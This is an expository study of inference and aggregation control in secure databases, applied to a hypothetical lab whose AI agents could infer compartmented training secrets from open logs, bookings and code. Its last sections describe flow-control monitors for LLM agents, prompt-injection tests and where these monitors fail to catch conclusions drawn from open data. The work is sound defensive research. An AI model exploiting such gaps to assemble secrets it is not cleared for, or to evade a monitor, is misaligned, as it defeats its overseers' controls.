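SRI built its ideas into a prototype called DISSECT. *Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems* (Qian, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) presented it as a tool for analysing database schemas, the definitions of tables and columns without the data in them. Designers could check a schema for channels, edit it, and recheck it after each change.

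DISSECT looked for two patterns. A compositional channel exists when a HIGH reference connects two tables that a chain of LOW references also connects. The route through the Acme employees is one, if the designer has declared which columns refer to which tables. A type-overlap channel exists when two columns hold the same sort of value, so that a user could match them even without a declared reference. The phone numbers that exposed XYZ could form such a channel. To find these channels, the designer had to specify which columns had the same or overlapping types, and some of the matches DISSECT reported were harmless.

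DISSECT could also repair a schema. The designer assigned a penalty to raising each column's label and selected the channels to close, and the program chose which labels to raise. Ashby and colleagues report that the finished prototype could detect both kinds of channel and find the best upgrades for some columns. It used only limited outside knowledge. The SRI group had planned to ask designers for more, but recognised that asking about every pair of columns would take too long.

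In AERIE, a project by Thomas Hinke and Harry Delugach of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, an owner instead names the facts to protect, and a program searches backward for data that would reveal them. One of their examples in the IFIP proceedings concerns a secret construction project and an equipment manufacturer's sales records. The program stores general facts, including that construction projects involve digging, that buckets dig, and that a backhoe has a bucket. It uses these to work back from the project to the backhoe, even though the sales records never mention construction. An order for a backhoe from Bridgeport, California, then suggests a construction project there.

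Buying a backhoe is only a clue that someone is planning a construction project, since people buy backhoes for other reasons. Hinke and Delugach considered accepting an inference whenever at least half of a project's features were present. That rule could mistake a sports event for a construction project, because both have funding, a location and staff, so the program has to know which features set a construction project apart.

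The owner can also use backward search to learn what kind of protection is possible. If every fact on the route is common knowledge, no label in the database can protect the secret, though a cover story might. If the route also requires specialist knowledge, the secret is safe from most people but not from specialists. A research agent is a specialist in its own field, so the difficulty of the subject will probably give a laboratory little protection.

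When a search finds nothing, the secret may be safe, but the program may also have needed more time, or a better program might have succeeded. Hinke and Delugach acknowledged all three possibilities and called inference detection an imperfect aid. Their prototype, Merlin, found second paths by using functional dependencies, rules that one value determines another, as an employee number determines a name, but Ashby and colleagues report that it missed genuine inferences.

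Schema tools miss inferences partly because some dependencies exist only in the data. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* gives the example of job titles and salaries. Two vice-presidents may earn different amounts, so the schema can't include a rule that title determines salary. But if everyone in a particular junior job earns the same, a user who knows one of their salaries can infer the others.

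Checking the data can sometimes rule out an inference channel, even one that would rely on outside knowledge. Ashby and colleagues describe Marks's argument that a database may contain both ends of a chain of reasoning even if it lacks the middle. If two training runs look identical in the open logs but used different recipes, no general rule, however obscure, can determine the recipe from those log entries. If identical entries always go with the same recipe, a chain of reasoning may connect them, or the match may be a coincidence.

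The check has to ignore run numbers and other unique identifiers, so it can't protect against a reader with outside knowledge about a particular run. It also doesn't rule out a good guess. It would not have helped the example lab when only run 10 used the secret recipe, because anything unusual in that run's log would correlate perfectly with the recipe.

### Raising labels, and what that costs

Designers usually close a channel by raising the label of a link in it. At Acme, the designer could make the badge table HIGH. But raising a link's label achieves nothing if the link is public knowledge or the law requires its publication.

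Rules about the data can be links too. Su and Özsoyoğlu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, describe a user who knows that every warship carries the same set of weapons. If the user may see one ship's weapons, hiding the others' is useless because the user can infer them. Labelling the rule would not help, because the user already knows it, so the owner has to give all the ships' weapons the same label. Similarly, if everyone in a laboratory knows that all runs in a series use the same recipe, the recipe needs the same protection for every run.

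A repair can also create a new channel. If Acme raised the classification of badge records only for employees on sensitive projects, those employees' absence from the open list would identify them. The SRI group therefore wanted designers to run DISSECT again after each change.

Fixing channels one at a time may also be wasteful. Suppose LOW users can also see employees' travel claims, which name the clients they visited. Two routes now lead from a project to its client, one using Works-On and Badges and the other using Works-On and Travel. If the burden on the company of raising each table is 6 for Works-On, 4 for Badges and 5 for Travel, the least burdensome way to fix each route separately is to raise Badges and Travel, for a total of 9. Raising Works-On alone closes both routes for a total of 6.

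The best choice is hard to calculate when hundreds of channels overlap. In one version of the problem, users know which values determine which others. The owner must label each determining value at least as high as the values it determines, while leaving as much data as possible available. Ashby and colleagues credit Su with proving that this version is NP-complete, as is the auditor's choice of which queries to answer. However, an owner can still accept a good solution that is not the best.

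The loss of useful data is a more serious difficulty. *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* (Chen, 2005) says that removing channels at design time often leads to over-classification. Catherine Meadows had stated the strictest rule, that an item's label should be at least as high as the labels of all the data that affect it. Like the full deniability standard for audits, this rule would block nearly everything that agents P and R now share in the example lab.

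### A second path into compartment R

Suppose the secret in compartment R is that the lab rewards its model for writing mathematical proofs that an automatic checker accepts. A register in R lists the runs that use this method. Agent P can't read the register, but it can read the log of run 12, the compute bookings and the shared code.

| Link | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12 to its method | Register in compartment R | R |
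| Run 12 to a job number | Run log | Open |
| Job number to processors and a software package | Compute bookings | Open |
| Software package to a proof checker | Shared code | Open |
| Proof checker to the source of the reward | Published research | Public |

The booking shows that the lab reserved 2,000 ordinary processors for exactly the six days of run 12 and loaded a package called vk3 on them. The shared code builds vk3 from a proof-checking program. Published papers describe running such checkers alongside training to score a model's answers, so Agent P concludes that the same is happening in compartment R.

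The three open links use shared identifiers, much like references between tables, so a tool like DISSECT could find them if someone gave it a description of the files. The last link is an assumption, because the checker might have been there only to test the model, and this makes the channel abductive. Even if agent P is right, it has learned the main idea of the method but not, for example, how the lab rewards a proof that is nearly correct.

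Military classification guides contained the same kind of gap. Victoria Ashby reported on a study of many such guides at the 1991 workshop whose proceedings Burns edited. In one case, individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan that determined them was classified. The lab has done the same with its compute bookings and the method that determines them.

The lab could hide the package names in the bookings, but the staff who run the computers need them to trace faults. If it hid only the names of packages used by compartment R, the gaps would show which runs to look at. It could instead replace every package name with a random number and keep the key in a restricted file. Agent P would still see that something ran on 2,000 ordinary processors throughout the training, and published papers, which the lab can't change, suggest what it was.

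### Who would supply the links

A database designer writes down most of the links when defining the tables. Research notes have no such definitions, so a sentence like "the checker crashed last night, so half the batch got no reward" can connect a program to a training method without anyone having recorded the link. To list the links by hand, the lab would need people cleared for both compartments who also knew the open files well. If it had 200 kinds of file and record, they would have 19,900 pairs to consider.

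The SRI group chose to analyse schemas because designers seldom change them, whereas data change constantly. In a laboratory, however, the design keeps changing too, because any engineer or agent can add a field to a log or write a new script on any day.

A language model could read the notes and suggest links that no schema contains. It could search forward from the open files, but it would face Morgenstern's problem that the possible conclusions are endless. Searching backward from the secrets, as AERIE did, looks more practical. The lab would give the model a list of secrets, ask what evidence would point to each one, and have it search the open files for that evidence.

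The searching model would have to know the secrets. Binns made the related point in the IFIP proceedings that users can still infer classified data after it is removed from a system, but a tool can no longer detect those inferences. The model's report would be at least as sensitive as the secrets, since it would list ways to discover them. The lab would have to keep the model's memory and notes away from agents P and R, even if all three were copies of the same system.

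The lab would also need to know how often the search failed. The AERIE team built a program called Genie to generate realistic databases containing inferences, so that it could test detection tools on them. The lab could likewise invent a small set of project files with known routes to an invented secret, and count how many of those routes the model found. People would have to check the results for false alarms, because a model that has been given the secret may flag hints of it in files that would mean nothing to other readers.

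Even a good score would apply only to the readers and files that existed when it was measured. DISSECT's users had to repeat their analysis when the schema changed. The lab would also have to repeat its search whenever it gave its agents a more capable model, because the new model might complete a chain that the old one missed.

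## When a collection is more sensitive than its parts

A designer closes an inference channel by raising the label of something along it. Sometimes no single item seems to deserve a higher label, yet the owner doesn't want uncleared users to have them all. In 1987, Dorothy Denning and her colleagues divided this aggregation problem into two parts, which Ashby and colleagues call data association and cardinal aggregation. In data association, the secret is the link between two different items, such as an employee's name and a salary. In cardinal aggregation, the danger comes from having many items of the same kind, such as the entries in a telephone directory. Researchers had a good remedy for data association by the end of the 1980s, but they still had no general remedy for cardinal aggregation in 1996.

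### A link can have its own label

Denning and Teresa Lunt both proposed storing the link in a separate table with a HIGH label, as in the repaired salary database and Acme's Client-Project table. The same design works for government contracts, where the names of companies and agencies may be LOW while a HIGH table lists which company works for which agency.

This works because the secret is a definite thing that a designer can store in one place. Matching a company to an agency requires reading the HIGH table, so the ordinary read rule protects every match, and the lists of companies and agencies stay fully usable. Users may still find ways to infer the link through other tables, but a designer can search for those as for any other inference channel.

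An owner without an MLS database can put ordinary file permissions on the table of pairs. This protection is weaker, because anyone allowed to read the table can pass a copy to someone who isn't.

### How many entries make a secret

An intelligence agency can't apply this remedy to its telephone directory, because the directory contains no separate link to move. Ashby and colleagues ask what the agency is trying to hide. The secret could be the total number of staff, the size of each department, or the identity of people with special skills, and each would need a different rule. If the secret is the size of one department, for example, a few dozen entries from that department matter more than a thousand from elsewhere.

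The US Army similarly classified its troop list as a whole but treated information about each organisation as unclassified, even when the organisation's mission was classified. Someone who collected only the entries for combat units would learn a lot about the Army's fighting strength. Withholding those entries might not be enough, because someone could also infer that strength from the entries for communications units.

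Network outages are the clearest example of why owners want such rules. An attacker gains little from knowing about one or two broken circuits, but a list of all current outages may show that the network temporarily depends on a single link. Treating every outage as sensitive would be impractical for the people who deal with outages. According to Ashby and colleagues, most cardinal rules come from this kind of conflict between an organisation's need to protect information and its need to work efficiently with outsiders who mostly handle unclassified material.

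Ashby and colleagues cite Catherine Meadows for the opposing view that cardinal rules are fundamentally unsound. Their own analysis supports her objection. A user who may read any entry can read all of them one at a time without breaking the read rule, and perhaps without anyone noticing. But cardinal rules probably persisted because an organisation can need a rule that its labels cannot enforce.

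Any number written into the rule is also hard to defend. Victoria Ashby's study of classification guides, summarised in the proceedings edited by Burns, found Army systems in which a set of five records was unclassified but a larger set was Secret, as was any sum or average over more than five records. A statistical database does the reverse, refusing queries about small groups and answering those about larger ones. Participants at the workshop suggested switching off sums for LOW users, allowing only prepared queries, or raising an alarm when someone requested too many records. Some thought the real secret was whatever a user could infer from the records, which would make the number five a crude substitute.

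Acme has the same problem with its employees' degrees. Each degree is unclassified, but the full collection would show which critical technologies the company works on. Ashby and colleagues ask whether a collection becomes sensitive when it covers everyone on one project, ten employees, ten per cent of employees, or all employees with blue eyes.

Database owners have tried several ways to limit how many records a user can collect. If a database has 1,000 records and any collection of more than 300 is sensitive, the owner could divide the records into ten blocks of 100 and let each user open three. But some users will need a record from a fourth block, and four users who cooperate can read everything. Alternatively, the owner could label 700 records HIGH, leaving only 300 that LOW users can read. This hides most of the database from LOW users, even though each record is harmless on its own.

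A third option is to classify everything HIGH and release single records on request. A switchboard operator does this by giving a caller who knows an employee's name that employee's number, but not the whole directory. This approach works as long as there are few requests. *Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposed limiting how much of each defined secret the database releases, which requires a running record of what every user has received.

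### Withholding one item from every dangerous set

T. Y. Lin of California State University, Northridge, defined aggregation more exactly in a paper printed in Lunt's *Research Directions in Database Security, II* (1990). In Lin's definition, there is an aggregation problem whenever the label a computer would calculate for a collection differs from the label the owner wants. The calculated label is the lowest one that is at least as high as each item's own. If the name Smith and the figure 500,000 are both Unclassified, the calculated label for the pair is Unclassified, but the owner may want it to be Secret.

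The owner can also give a combined result a lower label than its parts. In another of Lin's examples, the numbers of US troops in five European cities are labeled from Confidential to Top Secret, but the government may want to release their total, 2,331, to the press.

Lin called an aggregate simple if the whole set is more sensitive than its items but no smaller part of it is. Withholding any one item from a simple aggregate therefore makes the rest safe. The choice becomes more interesting when several aggregates overlap. Ashby and colleagues illustrate Lin's method with ten items and four simple aggregates:

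- {A, B, C}
- {A, C, F}
- {E, F, G, H}
- {D, F, Y, Z}

No item is in all four aggregates, so the owner has to withhold at least two items. F is in every aggregate except {A, B, C}, so the owner can make F and either A or C HIGH and leave the other eight items at LOW. Ashby and colleagues mention only these two pairs, but B and F would work equally well. Without F, the owner would need to withhold at least three items, such as A, D and E, because the last two aggregates have only F in common.

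The smallest set isn't always the best one to withhold. If everybody needs F, the owner may prefer to withhold A, D and E. If only A and F matter, the owner can release those two and withhold the other eight, which also leaves every aggregate incomplete.

The hitting set problem is to find a smallest set of items that includes at least one from every aggregate. It is NP-complete, like the choice of which labels to raise when many inference channels overlap. A computer can usually solve it quickly for a few dozen aggregates. A common shortcut is to pick the item that appears in the most unbroken aggregates, and then repeat. In Lin's example, the shortcut picks F and then A, B or C, which withholds as few items as possible. In other cases, it can withhold more than necessary.

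Lin's method applies to data association, but it can't solve cardinal aggregation, as the Army's five-record rule shows. If any six of 1,000 records form a sensitive aggregate, the owner has to raise at least one record in every possible group of six above LOW. That means raising at least 995 records, which leaves at most five at LOW.

Nested aggregates were also a problem. Lin considered six items that were each unclassified, but the first two together were Confidential, the first four Secret, and all six Top Secret. Under Lin's procedure, a security officer or a special mechanism ended up controlling the release of every item, which Lin admitted might not be very satisfactory.

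### What the example lab would have to withhold

In the example lab, agents P and R share the open level. Suppose that level now also includes supplier invoices, one of them for an archive of mathematics journals.

| Open source | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Run logs | Job numbers and the amount of training text |
| Compute bookings | The filtering job, and the package used during run 12 |
| Pooled scores | The nine-point rise in mathematics |
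| Shared code | The function that strips page layout from papers, and the build script for the proof checker |
| Invoices | The purchase of the journal archive |

Suppose the lab's staff identify three dangerous combinations. Bookings, scores and code together reveal the main idea of the data recipe, and so do invoices and scores. Logs, bookings and code reveal the reinforcement learning method. No source is in all three combinations, so the lab has to withhold at least two sources. Five pairs would work: scores with logs, bookings or code, and invoices with bookings or code. The agents use logs, scores and code every day, so the lab makes bookings and invoices HIGH.

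The calculation is correct only if the first combination is a simple aggregate. An agent that has read many papers on training data might need only the scores and the code to guess the recipe. Hiding the bookings would then not prevent that guess, and every pair that still works when hidden includes the scores or the code. The size of an aggregate depends on the reader's outside knowledge, which Lin's labels don't represent.

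Withholding the scores won't help either if agent R can test the base model itself. That leaves the code and the invoices as the only pair to withhold, but an agent without the shared code can do little research. The lab would do better to label smaller pieces. It could withhold the layout function, the build script and the invoices, and leave the rest of the code open. The lab would then withhold three items instead of two, but the agents would lose much less.

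Cardinal aggregation also occurs in research, particularly in records of failed experiments. Suppose agent R knows that compartment P began with twelve ideas for improving mathematics scores, one of which became the secret recipe. The lab publishes a note at the open level whenever an idea fails, so that nobody repeats the experiment. Each note removes one candidate, so eleven notes identify the recipe. If the lab stopped after eight, agent R could still try the remaining four ideas itself. The safe number of notes therefore depends on how many experiments agent R can run, and it falls as experiments become easier to run.

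### A wall that depends on what someone has read

Financial firms had a different rule for people who must not combine information. An analyst who has seen the confidential plans of one oil company may not advise its competitor, but may advise a bank. Brewer and Nash modeled this rule mathematically in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989).

In the model, all files about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any file. After that, they may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset they have already used or to a class from which they have read nothing. Someone who opens Oil Company A's files can still open Bank A's, but not Oil Company B's. These restrictions depend on which company in each class the analyst reads first, and nobody assigns that choice in advance, so the system has to record who has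 read what.

A second rule restricts writing. Suppose one analyst can read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copied the oil company's plans into the bank's files, the second would see both oil companies' secrets. The model therefore forbids analysts from writing to one company's files if they can read another's, so an analyst with access to two companies' files can't write to either. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) argued that the model was unduly restrictive and that ordinary labels could express the policy, which Brewer and Nash had denied.

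Ashby and colleagues note that this is not strictly an aggregation problem, since nobody considers two oil companies' files more secret together than apart. Meadows connected the two subjects in 1990 by extending the model to multilevel data and giving combinations of datasets their own levels. A user may open another dataset only if their clearance covers the combination of everything they would then have read. For example, if any two outage reports are unclassified together but any three are Secret, an uncleared engineer may open any two but not a third, while an engineer with a Secret clearance may open the third as well.

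### Keeping one agent out of both compartments

The example lab could put compartments P and R in one conflict-of-interest class. Any agent could then open either compartment, but never both. This would stop a single agent from collecting both methods from the compartments, but agent R could still work out the recipe from unrestricted files, because the rule limits only what an agent opens.

The lab would first have to decide what counts as one agent. Brewer and Nash warn against treating each combination of a user and a program as a separate subject, because the same person could then reach both oil companies' data through different programs. Similarly, if two copies of an agent share notes, the lab has to count them as one. A copy that starts with no notes or memory from either compartment could count as new, although a human analyst could not start over this way. But if the lab trained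 its next model on transcripts from both compartments, every copy of that model would already have been exposed to both.

Brewer and Nash proved that a firm enforcing a Chinese Wall needs at least as many analysts as there are datasets in its largest conflict-of-interest class, and it may need more if several analysts choose the same company. Enforcing the wall with AI agents would take only one agent per compartment.

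The harm to research is much greater. Suppose the lab wants to know which combination of data recipe and proof-reward scheme works best. Agent P could train five base models and give them to agent R, identified only by number. Agent R could try four reward schemes on each and return twenty scores. The lab would then know the best combination, but neither agent could explain why it was best. Neither agent could think of using the proof checker to remove faulty papers from the training data, because that idea requires knowledge of both methods. With ten compartments in the same class, no agent could study any of the 45 pairs of methods together.

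A financial firm can accept such a loss because no analyst has a legitimate reason to combine two competitors' secrets. A laboratory puts both methods into the same model, so combining them is part of the work. Meadows's version would suit the lab better because the lab could clear a few agents or employees for the combination.

The writing rule would also be burdensome. Once agent R had read compartment R, it could no longer add to the shared code, and someone would have to prepare a sanitised version of each contribution. Brewer and Nash let sanitised information pass freely, but they assume that sanitising works and leave inference out of their paper.

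### Combinations that nobody can list yet

Lin's method, Meadows's extension and the Army's rule all start with a list or definition of the dangerous collections. Ashby and colleagues state that there are no aggregates to deal with unless the security policy specifies them. The Army could at least name its fighting strength as the secret its troop list would reveal, because that strength already existed when someone wrote the rule.

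A laboratory often creates the pieces of a secret before it knows there is anything to protect. Suppose an engineer adds the layout function to the shared code in February, when filtered mathematical papers are one of twelve ideas. The filtering job appears in the bookings in March. The new scores arrive in May, when the laboratory first learns that the idea works and deserves protection. By then agent R may have read all three sources, and raising their labels can't undo that.

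The lab can't realistically check every combination in advance. The 200 kinds of file that gave 19,900 pairs also give 1,313,400 sets of three. It is easier to list the questions whose answers need protection. In February the lab already knows that it will want to protect the answer to "which mixture of text works best?", whatever the answer turns out to be. But a rule that withheld everything relevant to that question would withhold most of the open level, as Meadows's strict labelling rule would.

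The lab could instead keep all new work in its compartment and release pieces on request, as the switchboard operator does. If its agents made 1,000 requests a day and each took five minutes to review, the lab would need about 83 hours of review a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. They would need clearance for both compartments, and they would still have to judge each piece before anyone knew which idea would succeed.

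## Controllers that track what has already been released

Reviewers who release pieces on request have to remember what each reader already has. In the 1980s, researchers at Honeywell proposed having a program do this. They were designing LOCK Data Views, a multilevel secure database for a highly secure computer, and wanted it to check each new answer against everything it had released before. One of them, Bhavani Thuraisingham, later moved to MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. She and her colleagues there built a controller around the same policy and described it in 1993.

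### Checking every level that can see the answer

Under this policy, the controller keeps an environment, E(L), for each level L. E(L) now contains only what the database has released so far and what the designers presume people at that level know about the world. Earlier, it stood for everything a database may release at a level. Secret users may also read Unclassified answers, so E(Secret) includes everything in E(Unclassified).

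When a user at level L asks a question whose answer is X, the controller may release X only if the following holds for every level L* at or above L:

nothing that anyone could infer from E(L*) together with X lies above L*.

*Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines* (Thuraisingham, 1987) gave an early formal version, which counts a conclusion as a violation unless its level is at or below L*. This test also works for compartments, since a fact from compartment R is a violation for someone cleared only for compartment P, even though neither label ranks above the other.

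Checking level L alone isn't enough, because people with higher clearances also see the answer and know more. Suppose tankers' sailing dates are Unclassified, the list of which tanker supplies which fleet is Secret, and the date of a fleet's next operation is Top Secret. A clerk without a clearance who asks for the sailing dates can't infer anything classified from them, but officers cleared to Secret already have the supply list and could work out the date of the operation. The controller therefore has to withhold the sailing dates from the clerk. Relabelling them Secret wouldn't help, since the officers could still read them.

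The same thing can happen in the example lab. Suppose the lab removes job numbers and team names from its compute bookings, and only compartments P and R run large training jobs. A reader at the open level who sees a booking that mentions the proof checker can then conclude only that one of the two teams used it. But agent P knows from its own files that its team didn't, so it can conclude that compartment R did. To catch this, the controller has to check the booking against E(P) before releasing it to anyone at the open level.

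With two compartments, the lab would have four environments to check: open, P, R, and P with R. With ten compartments there could be 1,024, though the controller could skip any combination that nobody is cleared for.

Checking the higher levels also creates a covert channel. Whether the clerk receives the sailing dates depends on whether Secret users have already requested the supply list, so a program at Secret could signal the clerk by requesting the list or not requesting it. The controller could close this channel by assuming that Secret users already have everything they are entitled to read, but it would then withhold more from the clerk.

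### One history for everyone at a level

E(L) belongs to a level rather than a person, so users at the same level gain nothing by colluding. An auditor's pooled history has the same effect.

This protection makes less data available. Thuraisingham's 1987 paper shows how a controller could enforce a rule that names and salaries are Secret only in combination. Once the database has released a person's name at the Unclassified level, that person's salary becomes Secret, and vice versa. If a receptionist asks for the staff's names on Monday, a budget analyst at the same level can't see their salaries on Tuesday, even if the analyst has never seen the names. Access therefore depends on who asks first. The loss is permanent, because the controller can't assume that users forget.

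For human users, a single history is a pessimistic assumption, since most colleagues never compare their answers, but it suits agents that share notes.

### Rewriting the question

MITRE's controller could rewrite a question whose answer failed the check instead of refusing it, a technique called query modification. In the employee example from the 1993 paper, one rule classifies employees who earn more than $60,000 as Secret, and another classifies everyone in department 10 as Top Secret. When an uncleared user asks for all employees' names, the controller changes the question to ask only for employees who earn $60,000 or less and don't work in department 10. For a user cleared to Secret, it excludes only department 10. For a user cleared to Top Secret, it doesn't change the question.

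Four invented employees show the effect.

| Employee | Salary | Department | Who receives the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery | $45,000 | 20 | Everyone |
| Blake | $70,000 | 20 | Secret and Top Secret users |
| Casey | $50,000 | 10 | Top Secret users only |
| Drew | $80,000 | 10 | Top Secret users only |

The uncleared user receives one name and no sign that anything is missing. But if the user knows that Blake works there, the missing name shows that Blake either earns more than $60,000 or works in department 10.

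Query modification can also protect a secret that users would have to infer. Suppose ships' missions are Secret and their destinations are Unclassified, but sailors know that any ship bound for a particular port is joining a blockade. The controller stores this knowledge as a rule. When an uncleared user asks for the ships' destinations, the controller works backward from the secret missions to the port and adds a condition to the query that excludes ships bound for it. As with Blake, a user who has a full list of ships can see which one is missing. To prevent that, the controller would have to withhold every ship's destination.

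Thuraisingham pointed out in 1987 that query modification alone can't stop inference, because it considers one question at a time. An ordinary database also has no place for knowledge about the world beyond its tables. Thuraisingham proposed adding an inference engine, a program that derives new statements from stored facts and rules. A violation is then a chain of statements whose last statement is classified above the user's level. Each statement in the chain is in the environment, is part of the new answer, or follows from earlier statements. For example, "the *Champion* is bound for the port" and "ships bound for the port are joining the blockade" together imply "the *Champion* is joining the blockade", which is Secret.

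Ashby and colleagues describe the system that MITRE built on these ideas by adding a Constraint Processor to Allbase, a commercial database from Hewlett-Packard. The processor took account of the labelling rules, the rows that users had already fetched and a store of outside knowledge. It could modify a query beforehand or clean up the answer afterwards. Applying every rule to every query could slow responses, so a second program applied some of the rules when data entered the database.

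### Two kinds of inference out of seven

The controller can block only the inferences that its engine can make. Ashby and colleagues list seven strategies that people use:

- deduction from firm rules
- induction from examples
- analogy
- rules of thumb
- semantic association, which links two things because of what they are
- inferring that something exists because another fact mentions it
- statistical inference

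MITRE's prototype handled deduction and semantic association.

The controller would probably have missed Agent R's conclusion about the data recipe. A filtering job, a nine-point rise in mathematics and a function that strips page layout do not prove that compartment P trains on mathematical papers. Agent R chose the explanation that best fitted the clues, which is closer to induction and rules of thumb than to deduction. The lab could turn this guess into a deduction by giving the controller a rule that those three clues imply the recipe, but someone would first have to think of the rule, and whoever wrote it would need to know the secret.

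A language model could replace the inference engine. The lab would give it everything in E(open) and the next file, and ask what a reader could conclude. The model might partly cover the other five strategies, but nobody could be sure what it had missed. The lab would also have to add the results of agent R's own experiments to the environment, because the agent has that evidence even though no database released it.

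### LOCK's history files

LOCK (Logical Coprocessor Kernel) was a computer system designed to meet the A1 criteria. According to Ashby and colleagues, LOCK Data Views kept history files showing which data files the system had used to answer queries from LOW users. Once the data files used so far together held enough information for a compromise, the system could raise the level of the process making the query, the label of the answer, or the label of the file in question. Raising the level of the process keeps its later output away from LOW users. Raising the file's label affects everyone at LOW who needs that file, including people who have never used the others.

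Ashby and colleagues raise three objections to history-based control. It may be too cumbersome to use in practice. It detects only a very limited range of inferences, because it assumes that violations always show up as abnormal behaviour in the records. How much data it must store also depends on how long it keeps the history. They add that collusion remains difficult to counter. A shared environment for each level addresses that problem.

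The first objection is weaker for a lab that already records its agents' transcripts. So is the third, because a list of opened files takes little storage. But the lab can't safely delete old entries while its agents keep their notes, because an agent could combine a release whose entry was deleted with a new one. The second objection may be stronger than before. An agent that reads logs, bookings and code to explain an odd result is behaving normally, so nothing in its records would stand out.

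Binns suggested monitoring only the second paths that a designer had found but couldn't remove. Whenever someone changed a table on such a path, a trigger would check the labels again and alert a security officer if they no longer matched. The trigger would need either trusted status or a clearance as high as both paths. Ford Aerospace proposed a controller that would estimate the probability of an inference, but its research ended with a top-level design.

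### Labels that rise with everything an agent reads

LOCK's first response, raising the level of the querying process, resembles how some security systems now treat language model agents. These systems use information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where anything derived from it may go. An agent's context is all the input its model receives when producing the next step. In the simplest version, the context has a label that combines the labels of everything the agent has read. If agent R has read only open files, its label is open. Once it reads a file from compartment R, its label is R, and it may no longer write to the shared code. An agent cleared for both compartments would have the label {P, R} after reading from each.

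Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe FIDES, a 2025 system of this kind. Each label records the data's confidentiality and its integrity, meaning how far the system can trust it. When an agent combines two items, the result is at least as confidential as the more confidential one and no more trustworthy than the less trustworthy one. FIDES tracks integrity mainly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or file. FIDES checks the labels before every tool call and blocks the call if they break the tool's policy.

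*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a design that resembles LOCK's history files even more closely. The system classifies each resource when an agent opens it and updates a record of what the session has accessed. If any of three guards detects a violation, the system ends the session, whereas LOCK would have raised a label.

Rising labels restrict a lot of harmless work. If agent R opens a file in compartment R just to check when a meeting starts, its label still rises. It then can't fix a spelling mistake in the shared code until it restarts with an empty context or a person with the right clearance approves the change.

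### Planning before reading

Girrens and Wang built SPA, a system in which a planning model writes a complete list of steps for each request before it reads anything else. The steps may include tool calls, conditions and loops. A checker follows the labels through the list and rejects the plan if any step would break the policy. Otherwise, a simple interpreter carries out the steps and can't add, remove or reorder any. A second model, which has no tools, interprets untrusted text along the way, and its output inherits the labels of its inputs.

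SPA also handles notes that outlast the history. It stores each result with its label, and a later request that retrieves the result also retrieves the label. The planning model receives only a description of the stored result, such as "list of runs with their scores".

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, travel and banking tasks with prompt-injection attacks. Adding the label checks reduced attack success from 0.4% of 949 runs to zero, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. In a version that spread each task over several requests, the checks reduced attack success from 0.3% to 0.2% and completed tasks from 62.5% to 35.3%. Most of the protection in these tests therefore came from fixing the plan in advance, while the labels accounted for most of the drop in completed tasks.

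Those losses don't show how much the example lab would lose by using confidentiality labels. Plans usually failed because they passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted input, which is an integrity violation. The experiments turned integrity and confidentiality labels on and off together, and they used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano.

Fixing the plan first would probably hinder research more than the labels would. When agent R investigates an odd result, it reads a log, notices something and decides what to open next. SPA's planner could ask for the run with the highest score, but it would never see the scores, so it could not notice that two of them looked wrong. The lab could break the investigation into many requests, but the planner would still see only descriptions of the earlier results.

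### Following the history of each action

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system that lets an agent plan as it goes and checks each action against its history. PCAS records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows from earlier events to the later ones that depend on them. Before an agent acts, PCAS follows the arrows backward to collect everything that could have led to the action, which the paper calls the backward slice. A separate program, the reference monitor, then applies the owner's rules to the slice and allows or blocks the action. The guarantee that the rules are enforced doesn't depend on the model understanding them, but it does require every action to pass through the monitor.

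Suppose one copy of agent R reads a file in compartment R and writes a summary, a second copy shortens the summary, and a third tries to add a sentence from the shortened version to the shared code. The third copy has never opened compartment R, but the backward slice runs from its edit through both summaries to the original file. A rule against sending material from compartment R to the open level would block the edit.

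The rules are written in Datalog, a logic language that can follow such chains over any number of steps, and they can also refer to combinations. In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues gave an email assistant a file with hidden instructions to send secret merger plans to an outsider. One policy let the assistant read everything but blocked outside email once its history included both an untrusted file and sensitive data. Another followed Bell and LaPadula and compared the recipient's clearance with the agent's own. The assistant sent the plans in all five trials when only a written instruction forbade it, but never in the monitored set-ups. It completed a legitimate email task every time. The trials were few, and the model was the older GPT-4.1-mini.

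The paper's best-known result, a rise in policy compliance from 48% to 93%, comes from a customer-service test. Palumbo and colleagues chose six airline and retail tasks that tend to provoke particular violations, and ran each five times with three models. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight because it was booked by accident, which the airline doesn't accept as a reason, and then calls it a change of plans. Agents with the rules in their instructions often treated this as a new reason. The monitor checked the original reason and blocked the cancellation.

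The percentages are pass rates. The agents completed 43 of 90 trials correctly without the monitor and 84 of 90 with it. The monitor blocked every violation of its rules, and the six remaining failures were reasoning errors, such as leaving a passenger off a booking. The improvement would probably be smaller on tasks chosen at random.

PCAS also explains its refusals and suggests what the agent could do instead. This feedback helped the agents finish their tasks. In the lab, such explanations would be safe if the agent could have predicted them, as with simulatable refusals. But an explanation based on what another team's agent had read could reveal that team's work.

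### A HIGH conclusion with a LOW label

These systems and the MITRE controller rest on opposite assumptions. Flow control treats anything derived from HIGH data as HIGH. It does not require a model of what readers can infer, but it provides no basis for raising the label of a conclusion drawn entirely from LOW data.

If a fresh copy of agent R opens nothing in its own compartment and again works out the main idea of the recipe from the logs, bookings, scores and code, its conclusion is labelled open because all four sources are open. FIDES, SPA or PCAS with ordinary label rules would let the agent post it where the whole lab could read it. If the agent had first read a file from compartment R, the conclusion would be labelled R, still not P, and would stay inside compartment R, where nobody has clearance for the recipe.

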